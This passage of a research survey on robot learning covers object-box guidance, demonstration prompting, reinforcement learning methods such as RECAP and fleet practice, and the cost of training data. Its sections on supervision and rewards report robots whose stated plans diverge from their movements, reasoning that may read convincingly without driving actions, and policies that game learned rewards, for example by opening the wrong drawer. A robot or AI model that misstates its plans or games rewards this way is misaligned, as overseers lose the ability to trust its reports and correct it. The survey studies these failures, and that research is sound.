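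This vagueness also causes trouble in training. If several operators open the fridge in different ways under the same label, the policy may blend their movements into one that doesn't work. Physical Intelligence therefore supplements the label on each of π0.7's training recordings with the recording's length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note of any mistakes. The model can then learn from poor attempts without imitating them when someone asks for good work. A separate image generator also gives π0.7 a picture of how the scene should look at the end of the subtask, including the gripper's position.

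*Choose What to Manipulate* takes a simpler approach, in which an object detector finds the requested item and draws a box around it in the camera image. The policy receives the image with and without the box. It also keeps the first boxed image throughout the task, in case the detector later loses the object. The paper compares this policy with others that received a text instruction or a single point on the object. All three kinds of policy used the same movement data and basic network. The scores combine completed stages with speed, and the table averages them over two kinds of distractor.

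| Guidance | Rubbish disposal | Fetching a drink | Pressing a button | Pouring water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 46.5% | 47.5% | 62% | 41% |
| Point on the object | 73.5% | 68% | 83% | 61.5% |
| Box around the object | 90.5% | 90.5% | 94% | 89.5% |

The box policy's real advantage may be even larger, because it was also tested on new objects, while the text policy was tested only on objects from its training set. A box also shows the object's size, which helps the robot decide how wide to open the gripper. When the researchers removed the box from 60% of the images, the score on the first two tasks fell only from 90.5% to 80.8%. Without the saved first image, it fell from 89.4% to 25.7%.

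But these tasks suit pointing especially well, because they include drink brands and buttons that are hard to tell apart in words. Words can work much better for ordinary objects. According to *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, the robot chose among five objects and picked the one named in the instruction 86% of the time for familiar kinds of objects and 94% for unfamiliar kinds. Without web data in training, the figure for unfamiliar kinds fell to 80%.

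A box only identifies the object, while a demonstration can also show what to do with it. Paxton describes a group of 2026 systems that take a recording of a task as a prompt and attempt the task in a new setting without further training. In *Behavior Prompting Policy*, by Austin Patel and colleagues, the prompt is a single recording made with a hand-held gripper. In work published in *Science Robotics*, Edward Johns and his team taught a robot a thousand tasks in a day with one demonstration each, partly by dividing tasks into subtasks. The companies Skild, Generalist and Rhoda have presented larger models that learn from a demonstration in the prompt.

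Unlike the agents in ALFRED, these models are given a demonstration when they are used. They must work out from the recording what the person wants and produce suitable movements for the new scene. Paxton notes that this ability doesn't seem to arise by itself, so developers usually have to train for it by including earlier recordings in the model's input. A single demonstration then replaces new training for each task, but only after a great deal of general training.

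Paxton thinks the evidence conclusively shows that this approach scales to general manipulation. That seems too strong, since much of the evidence he cites comes from companies presenting their own models. A single demonstration can also be ambiguous. If someone puts the milk on the left side of the fridge, the recording doesn't show whether they always want it there or the right side was full. A short sentence could clarify that, so demonstrations and words may work best together.

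### Can stated steps make a robot easier to supervise?

If a robot announces "pick up the knife" before it moves, a person has a chance to stop it. This is useful only if the announcement reliably matches what the arm does next. The two may not match because the robot tries to carry out the stated step and fails, or because it does something else.

*Do What You Say* (2025) studies models that write a plan before acting and finds that most failures happen because the movements don't carry out the plan. It calls the mismatch between a written plan and its physical outcome a "faithfulness gap" and proposes checking for it while the robot runs. This definition covers failed attempts as well as plans that misstate what the robot is attempting. A robot that announces "pick up the cup" and then drops it has a gap, even though its words accurately described what it was attempting.

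A more direct test is to change the words and see whether the movement changes too. When people gave RT-H phrases that were unusual for the task, such as telling the arm to move away from a jar it was supposed to close, the arm usually moved as instructed. RT-H's labels come directly from recorded movements, which probably makes the link between words and movement unusually strong.

*Says Left, Reaches Right* (November 2026) found a much weaker link between the stated plan and the movement in the model G0.5. The researchers edited the network's internal activity so that its plan named the other arm, but the predicted movement did not switch to that arm. Someone monitoring the plan would have expected the wrong arm to move. The study ran the model offline, without a robot, and the edits were artificial, so it shows that the plan and the predicted movement can disagree, but not how often this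 happens in normal use.

The design of these models makes such a separation possible. The lower level receives the camera images even if it never receives the goal, and in a familiar scene the images may be enough to predict the usual movement. If every recording that starts with a dirty plate by a sink ends with the plate in the sink, the policy can predict the movement without learning what the words mean. In some models, the action expert also reads the network's internal state, which can contain information that never appears in the text. Explanations that another model wrote after the fact, like those in *HALO*, could add to the problem by training the robot to produce plausible reasons that had no part in choosing the movement.

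Developers have started to train models so that their words and actions agree. The Astribot Team's Lumo-1, described in *Mind to Hand*, generates several combinations of reasoning and action for the same situation, and training makes those with higher reward scores more likely. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a critic named Pinocchio to judge whether the reasoning fits the scene and whether each step follows from the last, then used its scores as a reward. On an artificial test set of rare situations, the resulting policy was 1.6 times as responsive to changes in the situation as a leading alternative. This is encouraging, but such a critic judges how the reasoning reads, so a model might learn to write convincing text without relying on it more to choose actions.

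Even accurate announcements can be hard for a person to use. In Hi Robot, a skill lasts one to three seconds, so five minutes of work would involve 100 to 300 commands, and few people could check them all in time. Longer subtasks such as "clear the table" would be easier to follow, but they would leave more of the robot's behaviour unstated, including whether it is about to pick up a knife. Software could screen every command and stop the robot at the dangerous ones, but it would miss cases where the stated step was to pick up a spoon and the arm reached for the knife.

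## Learning by trial and error from a goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts the task, receives a reward that depends on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. It doesn't need demonstrations. The simplest reward is 1 if the whole task succeeds and 0 otherwise. This is called a sparse reward, and its average is the success rate. Practice can reduce both compounding error and the imitation gap, because the agent learns from its own mistakes and its own camera images.

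### Why a success reward is slow

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and at each step only one of ten possible actions is right. An agent that acts at random succeeds on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. At one attempt per second, its first reward would take about three trillion years. Until then every attempt scores 0, so the scores give no information about which actions are better. Real tasks are easier because there are many ways to succeed, such as taking different routes to a fridge, but long tasks still have this problem.

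Demonstrations give the agent a better starting point. If it first learns from them to choose the right action 90% of the time, it completes all 20 steps in about 12% of its attempts, so it has both successes and failures to learn from.

Shaped rewards give the agent credit for partial progress. If it received a reward after each correct action and could retry from the same point, it would need about ten tries per step, or 200 in total. But someone has to define progress, and the definition can be wrong. When the task is to find an object, designers often reward the agent for getting closer to it. *PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that the usual shaped rewards for this task penalise exploration. An agent looking for a sofa may lose reward for checking an empty bedroom if doing so takes it farther from the sofa, even though it couldn't have known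 where the sofa was.

Simulation lets an agent make many more attempts, but each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Even at a million attempts per second, the 20-step task would take about three million years. Simulation therefore helps most when the agent already succeeds occasionally or receives some reward for progress.

### Finding objects with and without demonstrations

For PIRLNav, people steered a simulated robot through 77,000 searches for objects in scans of real homes, which took about 2,378 hours. Ramrakhya and colleagues trained an agent to imitate these searches, then let it practise by trial and error, with a reward only for stopping within a metre of the right kind of object. In validation homes, practice raised its success rate from 64.1% to 70.4%. Without demonstrations, the agent failed to learn the task.

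This type of reinforcement learning also trains a critic, a network that predicts how much reward the agent will get from its current situation. If an attempt goes better than predicted, training makes its actions more likely. Behaviour cloning doesn't produce a critic, so an agent that switches from copying to practice starts with an untrained one, whose poor predictions can quickly ruin a good policy. A critic trained on the demonstrations would predict too much reward, because they all end in success.

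Ramrakhya and colleagues therefore kept the policy fixed at first and trained only the critic on the agent's own attempts, then gradually began to train the policy too. In a test with 20,000 demonstrations, cloning alone gave 52.0% success. Adding trial-and-error training raised this to 53.6% without the staged schedule and to 61.9% with it.

Practice can replace some of the demonstrations. With 35,000 demonstrations and practice, the agent reached 66.4% success, more than with all 77,000 and no practice. The kind of demonstration still matters after practice. The third column of this table shows success after cloning alone. For the last column, Ramrakhya and colleagues chose three cloned policies with the same success rate of about 48% in training homes and let each practise.

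| Source of demonstrations | Number | Cloning alone | After practice from equal starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 240,000 | 6.4% | 43.6% |
| Automatic exploration | 70,000 | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| People | 77,000 | 64.1% | 66.1% |

After practice, the agent that began with shortest paths did well in its training homes but poorly in new ones. The agent that began with human searches seems to have learned habits that worked better in new homes, even though all three agents started practising at the same level.

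A year later, *PoliFormer* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a navigation agent entirely by reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations. The agent found its target object in 85.5% of episodes on a benchmark where SPOC, which copies shortest paths, reached about 57%. Training SPOC on 2.3 million paths instead of 100,000 didn't help much. Zeng and colleagues suspect this is because expert paths contain few recoveries from mistakes.

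PoliFormer needed hundreds of millions of training steps in 150,000 computer-generated houses. Training ran 192 simulations at once on 32 graphics processors for about four and a half days. A physical robot taking one step per second would need more than three years for every 100 million steps. The trained policy worked on two kinds of physical robot without further training, and beat earlier agents on them by 13.3 and 33.3 percentage points.

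PIRLNav's failure without demonstrations therefore doesn't show that search always requires them. PoliFormer trained in far more varied houses and used a larger network, and no experiment shows which difference mattered most. PoliFormer only had to move around and recognise objects, which is easier to simulate than folding a shirt or pouring coffee.

### How RECAP works

A robot arm that practises on real objects can't make hundreds of millions of attempts, so it usually starts from demonstrations. Practice is then meant to get it past what *FORCE* (2026) calls the "imitation ceiling", the limit that demonstration quality sets on a policy that only copies demonstrations.

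Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, do this with a method called RECAP. They first train a vision-language-action model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. For each new task, such as making espresso, they then follow these steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the task.
2. Let the robot attempt the task. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
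3. Train a value function, a network that predicts how many steps remain until the task is complete.
4. Use its predictions to label each action in the data as good or bad.
5. Retrain the policy on all the data, with these labels as an extra input, and go back to step 2.

The reward is −1 for every step, 0 for finishing successfully, and a large negative number for failing. A value of −1,000 therefore means that the network expects the robot to need another 1,000 steps. To judge an action, RECAP calculates its advantage over the next 50 steps, which take one second:

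advantage = rewards over 50 steps + value afterwards − value now

Suppose the robot is about to pick up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, and the value is −1,000. If the robot gets a good grip and the value rises to −900, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000, or +50. If it picks up the portafilter at a bad angle and the value falls to −1,200, the advantage is −250. The failure might come much later, when the portafilter doesn't fit into the machine, but the value function can link it to the grip.

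RECAP usually sets the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data counts as good. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in its prompt. When the robot is in use, the prompt always contains "Advantage: positive". As with π0.7's quality scores, the robot can therefore learn from bad attempts without imitating them.

Human corrections always count as good, whatever the value function predicts. They help the robot avoid large mistakes and find solutions it might not discover by itself. They are less useful for small improvements such as speed, partly because taking over disrupts the movement. The table shows how much data Amin and colleagues collected during practice. They don't give clear figures for the demonstrations they collected for each task beforehand.

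| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds |

On varied laundry and espresso, practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π*0.6* (2025), says that the success rate for espresso also more than doubled. That contradicts the paper's figures, because if espresso failures roughly halved to under 10%, the policy already succeeded most of the time before practice, and its success rate could not have doubled.

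The T-shirt task is the best test of practice alone, since nobody corrected the robot. Completions per hour rose by 50% over two rounds, and the success rate passed 90% after the first round. In another test, the robot learned through practice to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, and it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues present this second test as learning without corrections, but their appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment.

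### Minutes of practice, and fleets of robots

Several 2026 methods need less practice because they leave the large model unchanged and train a small network to adjust its actions. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) uses such a network to improve the most delicate part of a task. For plugging in an Ethernet cable, the network needed 15 minutes of robot data, although training took two hours with resets and other delays. The median attempt then took 66 time steps, compared with 146 for a person steering the robot and 228 for the original model. Half of the attempts were faster than any of the demonstrations, so the robot was no longer limited to the speed of the examples it had imitated.

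Similar methods work on other tasks. *EXPO-FT* (2026) reports highly reliable performance on a range of tasks after an average of 19.1 minutes of practice, though a person still had to reset the scene between attempts. Its successor, described in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), uses the latest camera image to adjust each action just before the robot carries it out, because the scene can change while the large model is still calculating. For two robots working together, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps the large model fixed and learns which random noise to feed into it. The full training method raised average success on physical tasks by 44%.

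Other researchers pool the experience of many robots. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots for eight tasks, including restocking shelves and brewing tea. They first trained it on demonstrations, recordings of earlier policies, and sessions in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. The robots then practised for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of data. They received a reward only for finishing the task, and people could still intervene.

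Training moves the policy towards

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) ÷ λ)

where π_ref is a policy cloned from demonstrations, Q(s, a) is the critic's prediction of future reward after action a in situation s, and λ controls how far the new policy can move from the old one. An action becomes more likely if the critic rates it highly, but an action that π_ref would never choose stays at zero.

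On the four long tasks, the average score was 0.68 after cloning, 0.79 after reward-based training on the existing data and 0.91 after practice. A version of DAgger in which people take over when the robot needs help reached 0.73. These scores give partial credit, so the average of 0.95 that Wang and colleagues report for all eight tasks isn't a success rate.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) uses a fleet of up to 96 robots and has the strongest results of these studies. It tested five tasks, including folding clothes and packing a phone, on two robots that had taken no part in training. Mean success was 36.3% after demonstrations, 81.0% after human corrections and 97.3% after the fleet's own practice. During that practice, people only marked attempts as successes or failures and reset the scene. People steering the robots scored about 17 points lower than the final policies.

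In the last stage, the policy imitates successful attempts by any of the robots, without using a value function. When an attempt fails, the program takes about three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end, finds the ten most similar stretches in successful attempts, and uses them more often in training. For example, if one robot fails to fit a charger into its box, the policy trains more on stretches where other robots succeeded from a similar position.

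The improvement depended on this selection. On phone packing with 16 robots, success rose from 79.2% to 86.7% when the policy trained on the selected attempts, but fell to 64.2% when it trained on successful attempts chosen at random. It also depended on fleet size. With 96 robots the policy reached 98.3%, but with eight it did worse than before practice. Each robot practised for the same time, so the larger fleet's data was both more plentiful and more varied.

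The next table summarises the guidance that the main systems had. Their results aren't comparable because the tasks differ.

| System | Guidance before practice | Human input during practice |
|---|---|---|
| PIRLNav | 77,000 human demonstrations | None |
| PoliFormer | No demonstrations | None |
| RECAP | Tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then more for each task | Success labels, resets, some corrections |
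| Learning while Deploying | Demonstrations, earlier attempts, exploration of failures | Success labels, some corrections |
| Learning from Fleet Experience | Demonstrations and human corrections | Success labels and resets |

None of the physical systems learned from the goal alone. In the fleet study, human corrections raised success by 45 points and practice added another 16. But practice removed 86% of the failures that remained after the corrections, which matters a great deal for robots left unattended.

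### What a goal leaves out

The main objection to learning from a goal is that a goal specifies what to achieve but not how. If a robot receives a reward whenever a plate ends up in the rack, a chipped plate earns as much as an intact one unless someone checks. Demonstrations contain many limits that nobody writes down. For example, a person steering a robot doesn't normally slam the dishwasher or swing a knife past someone's face. Practice can teach the robot to ignore these limits if doing so earns more reward.

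RECAP's reward can favor rough attempts over careful ones because it subtracts 1 for every step. A rough attempt that takes 1,000 steps scores better than a careful one that takes 1,500 if both count as successes. Amin and colleagues counted dropping the portafilter or spilling the coffee as failures, which discourages those particular accidents. They also found that pushing the finished policy too strongly towards high-advantage actions could make its movements overly aggressive.

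In other documented cases, robots earn reward without doing what the person asked. *SOLE-R1* (2026) tested general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini as judges that watch a robot and score its progress. Robots trained on these scores mainly learned behaviour that looked like progress but didn't complete the task. For example, the judges missed brief events or gave credit when an object was only close to its target.

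A policy can get better at a task and learn the wrong behaviour at the same time. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images against the instruction. Success rose from 17.2% to 27.4%, but failures from opening the wrong drawer also rose, from 14.1% to 25.0% of attempts. Both rates also rose when they ran the policies on a physical robot, with 120 attempts for each row of this table.

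| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's own check of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Someone who looked only at the success rate would conclude that training with Robometer had worked. Testing the reward model beforehand might not have revealed the problem either. Robometer distinguished successes from failures well overall, because most failed attempts achieved very little, but it could hardly distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one.

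If the reward model's score replaces Q, the formula from *Learning while Deploying* shows why both outcomes increase. Suppose that, out of 100 attempts, 17 open the right drawer, 14 open the wrong one and 69 open neither. If opening either drawer scores 0.8, everything else scores 0.2 and λ is 1, the shares become about 25%, 20% and 55%. Training shifts attempts from the low-scoring group to both of the others. Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would cause trouble. In that arrangement, stacking the wrong block rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, but it didn't rise in the other two.

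One response is to add constraints, so that the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping a measure of harm, such as the number of times the gripper presses too hard, below a limit on average. Individual runs can still exceed the limit, so a separate controller can also cap the arm's speed and force. Constraints suit harms that someone has thought of and the robot can measure. A force sensor can detect a hard push, but it can't detect that the robot is wiping the table with a guest's scarf.

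A learned reward can cover some of what nobody wrote down, but it has its own errors, as the drawer task shows. Luo and colleagues corrected theirs by redrawing each attempt with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place. Opening the wrong drawer then no longer looked like progress. This works well in simulation, where the program knows the position of every object, but would be harder for a robot practising in a real kitchen. It would also work poorly for tasks in which the robot has to move an unmentioned object out of the way first.

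Many developers also keep the policy close to demonstrated behaviour. Wang and colleagues do this through π_ref, and Physical Intelligence penalises its small network for moving too far from the large model's action. This should help against behaviour that the starting policy never shows, such as swinging the arm at full speed, but it doesn't help much against mistakes that the policy already makes. Before any reward training, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of its simulated attempts, so it could do so more often while its policy stayed close to the starting one. The policies trained with Robometer ended up about as close to the starting policy as those trained on rewards that didn't cause the problem. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the starting policy's own attempts before training begins, to see whether any kind of failure earns a higher reward than the attempts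 it could replace. In all nine of their studies, this check correctly predicted whether training would make the failure more common.

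## What guidance costs and which cheaper data can replace it

The physical robots that got better through practice all started from demonstrations. Demonstrations mostly come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task, so every hour of data ties up both a robot and an operator. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, adds that operators often can't feel what the gripper is touching, which makes it hard to record delicate movements well. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful, but Potter gives no percentage.

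### The price of one demonstration

Three guides from a robotics vendor give rough US prices. According to *Why Cost Transparency Matters*, an operator in a mid-cost city earns $20 to $35 an hour, and overheads such as benefits and payroll tax add 30–40%. *Why Real-World Robot Data Matters* estimates that an operator with a $500 virtual-reality headset can record 15 to 25 demonstrations of a tabletop task per hour. *Why Cost Tracking Matters* spreads the price of the robot arm over three years, assuming 40 demonstrations a day.

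| Item | Basis | Cost per recording |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | $26–49 an hour with overheads, 15–25 recordings an hour | $1.04–3.27 |
| Robot arm | $8,000–50,000 | $0.18–1.12 |
| Cameras and controls | Several devices, also spread over time | $0.05–0.50 |

A recording therefore costs between about $1.30 and $4.90. The station also needs a table, fixtures and often a safety enclosure, which together cost $1,500 to $11,000. The calculations below use $3 per recording and a 50% usable rate, which makes $6 per usable demonstration. The 50% is only an illustration, since Potter's "fraction" could be much higher or lower.

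ABC-130K, an open dataset from XDOF, contains 130,703 episodes teleoperated on a station with two robot arms, totaling 3,590.7 hours, or about 99 seconds per episode. Voxel51's *ABC 130k*, an unofficial repackaged version, lists 195 tasks. At $3 each, the episodes would have cost about $390,000 to record. Anyone with similar arms can now train on them without paying to record them again.

Time and space also limit how many demonstrations developers can collect. *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot*, an essay on data collection, estimates that one robot produces roughly three hours of demonstrations a day. At that rate, a single robot would need 91 years to produce 100,000 hours. Developers can use more robots, but they need space for them. AgiBot World, another large dataset, took 100 humanoid robots and a purpose-built site of 4,000 square metres to produce 2,976 hours.

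### What steps and modules cost

Step-by-step instructions have no comparable market price, because the user usually writes them. ALFRED's instructions, for example, add about 80 words to the goal, which would take two minutes to type at 40 words a minute. If the user's time is worth $15 an hour, that comes to $0.50 per request. Typing the instructions can also take longer than doing a simple task by hand, such as putting an apple in the microwave.

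Labeling training recordings is a separate expense. *Why Cost Tracking Matters* warns that detailed labels, such as how the robot gripped the object, can cost as much as the operator or more. In ABC-130K, only 42,980 episodes, about a third, have annotations. But software can now write many of these labels. Xiaomi used a vision-language model to describe over 100,000 hours of recordings in roughly two weeks. Cheaper labels reduce the cost of training, but they don't reduce how much the user has to type.

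Modular agents need engineering instead. FILM's templates took only minutes to write, but its developers also had to build the rest of the system. Suppose a comparable system for a physical robot takes three engineers a year, at $200,000 each. That $600,000 would pay for 100,000 usable demonstrations. These figures are assumptions, and a robot that folds laundry would need much more than FILM's movement program. The engineering cost grows with the number of skills and robot bodies, but hardly at all with the number of homes.

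### A cost formula

A simple formula puts these costs together:

total cost = C + S × D × p + R × w

C is the cost of central training, including shared data, engineering and computing. S is the number of sites, D is the number of usable demonstrations recorded at each site, and p is the price of one demonstration. R is the number of requests for which someone has to write steps, and w is the cost of writing the steps for one request.

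For a factory cell, S is 1. In Le Fil Robotique's *Simplexity Robotics entraîne un seul robot à servir deux tours CNC* (2026), the company Simplexity says it used 600 real trajectories to train one robot to load and unload two computer-controlled lathes with about 0.5 mm of clearance. Suppose the factory also pays an engineer $50,000 to adapt an existing model, and changes the job 50 times a year. Between changes, the robot can reuse the same instructions for thousands of parts.

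For the household case, suppose a company puts robots in 10,000 homes and records 50 usable demonstrations of each of 20 tasks in every home. Each household makes ten requests a day and writes out the steps for each one. Suppose also that central training costs $10 million.

| | One factory cell | 10,000 homes |
|---|---|---|
| Central training | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Local demonstrations | 600 × $6 = $3,600 | 10,000 × 1,000 × $6 = $60 million |
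| Writing steps, first year | 50 × $0.50 = $25 | 36.5 million × $0.50 = $18 million |
| Total, first year | About $54,000 | About $88 million |

Guidance is cheap in the factory. Precise work is slower to record than tabletop tasks, but even at ten times the tabletop price, the demonstrations would cost $36,000, less than an expensive robot arm. Writing the steps costs almost nothing because the robot repeats them, so they are written only once.

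In the homes, the local demonstrations cost the most in the first year. An operator would have to spend about 100 hours in each home, which few households would accept, and the total would be a million hours. The company pays for these demonstrations only once, unless it changes the robot or the household changes its furniture or appliances. Step-by-step instructions, however, take each household about 122 hours every year, and during the fourth year the total value of that time overtakes the cost of the local demonstrations.

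A developer can avoid most of the cost of local recording by recording at a varied set of training sites instead. Lin and colleagues' recipe uses 1,600 demonstrations per task, spread over 32 places. For 20 tasks, that is 32,000 demonstrations, which cost $192,000 even at teleoperation prices, compared with $60 million for local recording. The recipe is cheaper than local recording only if the robot will work at more than 32 sites, so it doesn't make sense for a single factory cell. It also assumes that the resulting policy is good enough in a new home, and Lin and colleagues tested fairly short tasks.

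Language models can do most of the writing, as the ALFRED planners did. The last term then becomes the cost of running the model, and users only have to write the details that aren't available to the model, such as which mug belongs to a guest.

### Demonstrations without a robot

With a handheld gripper, a person can record demonstrations without a robot. The person does the task holding a gripper like the robot's, with a camera attached. Software reconstructs the gripper's path from the recording, and this path supplies the actions for the policy to copy. People can take these grippers into homes, shops and offices, which can make the data more varied as well as cheaper.

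*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes the largest effort covered here. Its model first learned from over 100,000 hours of handheld recordings. At the hourly rates above, the operators' time alone would cost between $2.6 million and $4.9 million. Xiaomi cut the recordings into clips of equal length, and a vision-language model described how the gripper and objects changed in each clip. The robot policy learned to produce the movement that leads to the described change.

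The handheld data wasn't enough on its own, so Xiaomi then trained the model on about 10,000 hours of further data, including over 7,200 hours from its own robots. This stage taught the model to control robot bodies and to follow commands instead of descriptions of change.

Xiaomi measured the effect of the handheld data by varying the amount used in the first stage and keeping the second stage the same. The tests covered four household tasks, including putting away shoes and tidying a sofa, in new rooms with new objects.

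| Handheld recordings in the first stage | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours doubled the success rate, and the last 10,000 added six points. Xiaomi limited the experiment to 20,000 hours to save compute, so the experiment doesn't show what the other 80,000 added.

New tasks also needed new robot demonstrations. Xiaomi Robotics' project page, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), compares the full model with π0.5 on four tasks missing from Xiaomi's earlier robot data. Each success rate comes from ten attempts.

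| Task | Xiaomi, under 10 hours per task | π0.5, same data | Xiaomi, under 40 hours per task | π0.5, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 70% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Refilling a printer | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Loading laundry | 80% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Packing a box | 80% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 75% | 40% | 85% | 53% |

The hours are averages over the four tasks. Xiaomi's model did better with the smaller amount of data than π0.5 did with four times as much. The two models also differ in design, so the handheld recordings may not explain the whole gap. The drop in printer refilling is one attempt out of ten and probably means nothing.

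The last stage may not need robot demonstrations. In handheld recordings, the software's estimate of the gripper's position can drift, the cameras can miss part of the scene, and the streams from different sensors may not line up in time. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) describes equipment that measures the gripper's position to within 3 mm and synchronises all the sensors. Software replays each recording in simulation, and about 96% pass both the reconstruction and the replay. This figure is much clearer than any available for teleoperation, although passing the replay doesn't guarantee that a demonstration is useful for training.

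The project trained three existing models on handheld recordings of the test tasks, and copies of them on teleoperated demonstrations. Compared with the teleoperated copies, the handheld versions' success rates were 2.5 percentage points lower, 3.1 points higher and 0.6 points lower. This is impressive because operators recorded the teleoperated demonstrations in the test scene, while the handheld recordings came from elsewhere. However, the tests spread 960 attempts over six policies, so they could easily have missed a real difference of a few points. The two kinds of data also contained different numbers of demonstrations.

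One of the three models, π0.5, had already learned from other robots, so the handheld data replaced only its final demonstrations for the task. Even where handheld data replaces all teleoperation, the policy still copies expert trajectories, and a person must perform each one, though without needing a robot.

### Recordings of people at work

Video of people doing things with their own hands is even easier to collect. But as *AtomEgo* (2026) points out, a robot can't directly carry out human motions. A video of a hand picking up a cup contains no motor commands, and the hand has more fingers than most grippers.

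Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining*, convert such recordings into training data for λ0, a policy for humanoid robots that walk while handling objects. People wore a camera at the height of the robot's head, a headset and body trackers, and recorded 500 hours of activities such as cooking, cleaning and carrying large objects. At the operator wages above, that would take between $13,000 and $25,000 in labour. Converting a recording takes three steps:

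1. The trackers record the body's movement, and software reconstructs the position of each finger joint from the video.
2. A controller makes a simulated robot follow the body's movement, which produces robot positions that go with the video.
3. Another program converts the finger movements into commands for the robot's hands.

λ0 learned from public videos of hands first, then from the 500 hours, and finally from teleoperated demonstrations on the robot. The table shows what happened when the team left out one or both kinds of human data. The robot demonstrations stayed the same, and each version made 40 attempts at four tasks, such as moving a box and placing a chair.

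| Human data before the robot demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 15.0% |
| Public hand videos | 22.5% |
| 500 hours of whole-body recordings | 50.0% |
| Both | 62.5% |

The whole-body recordings clearly contributed more than the hand videos. They show how a person bends, reaches and walks while holding something, which hand videos mostly leave out. Among the other policies, π0.5 had the highest success rate, at 40%.

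Human recordings can also help a policy handle objects that the robot demonstrations don't include. In a separate test with partial credit, λ0 scored 48.4% on such objects without human data and 55.8% with recordings of people handling them. The gain was modest, and the policy still did better on objects from the robot demonstrations. Xu and colleagues tested only one model of humanoid, and they note that differences in body proportions and viewpoint make the conversion imperfect.

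Much larger video collections seem to help mainly in unfamiliar surroundings. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) trained policies on up to 50,000 hours of first-person video before training them for a simulated robot benchmark.

| Human video | Success in new scenes | Success in randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 hours | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 hours | 73.2% | 42.9% |

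In the benchmark's standard scenes, success stayed between 87.4% and 89.0% regardless of how much video the policy had learned from. The video would therefore add little for a robot in a factory cell that never changes, but it could help a household robot a lot.

Human recordings are still demonstrations, and collecting λ0's 500 hours of them required people with special equipment. Using these recordings moves part of the cost from operators and robots to trackers and conversion software. λ0 also needed teleoperated demonstrations in its last stage, so the cost of robot demonstrations still matters, even if developers need fewer of them.

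### AI agents in simulation

An AI agent can replace both the human demonstrator and the physical robot, for example by performing the task in simulation and keeping its successful attempts as training data. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Agent SDK, a general-purpose agent with no robot-specific training. Without demonstrations, the agent succeeded in 84.9% of attempts on the LIBERO benchmark, 85.7% on ManiSkill3 and 96% on MetaWorld. These rates are close to those of vision-language-action models trained on up to 100 demonstrations per task. One round of human feedback raised the LIBERO score to 88.2%.

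The agent had direct access to the simulation's state, which a robot with a camera doesn't have. Its successful runs could still serve as training data, as the paper suggests, but they would probably contain no searching, the same flaw as in the ALFRED planner's demonstrations. The policy would still learn from expert trajectories, but a program would produce them, so each extra demonstration would take computing time instead of a paid person's time.

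The other way is to have a coding agent build the training environment and let the robot policy learn by trial and error. O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, discusses research by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and others in which coding agents set up simulations and write the reward functions. If the arm keeps failing to drop a syringe into a disposal box, for example, an agent can change the shape of the box or rewrite the reward. This does remove the need for expert trajectories, because the policy learns from rewards instead of copying demonstrations.

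O'Shei argues that this replaces a data shortage with a testing problem. The policy adapts to the simulator's assumptions, which may be wrong about a physical arm's friction, gear slack and sensor noise. An error in the reward function can also teach the wrong behaviour, as happened with a learned reward in the drawer experiment. Someone still has to test the policy on a physical robot, and for delicate tasks those tests could cancel out much of the saving.

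Real-world measurements can reduce the mismatch. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes software from SceniX, which joined World Labs in July 2026. The software turns one physical task into many simulated versions. This still requires some physical recording but spreads its cost over many training scenes.

### Robots that need no demonstrations of their own

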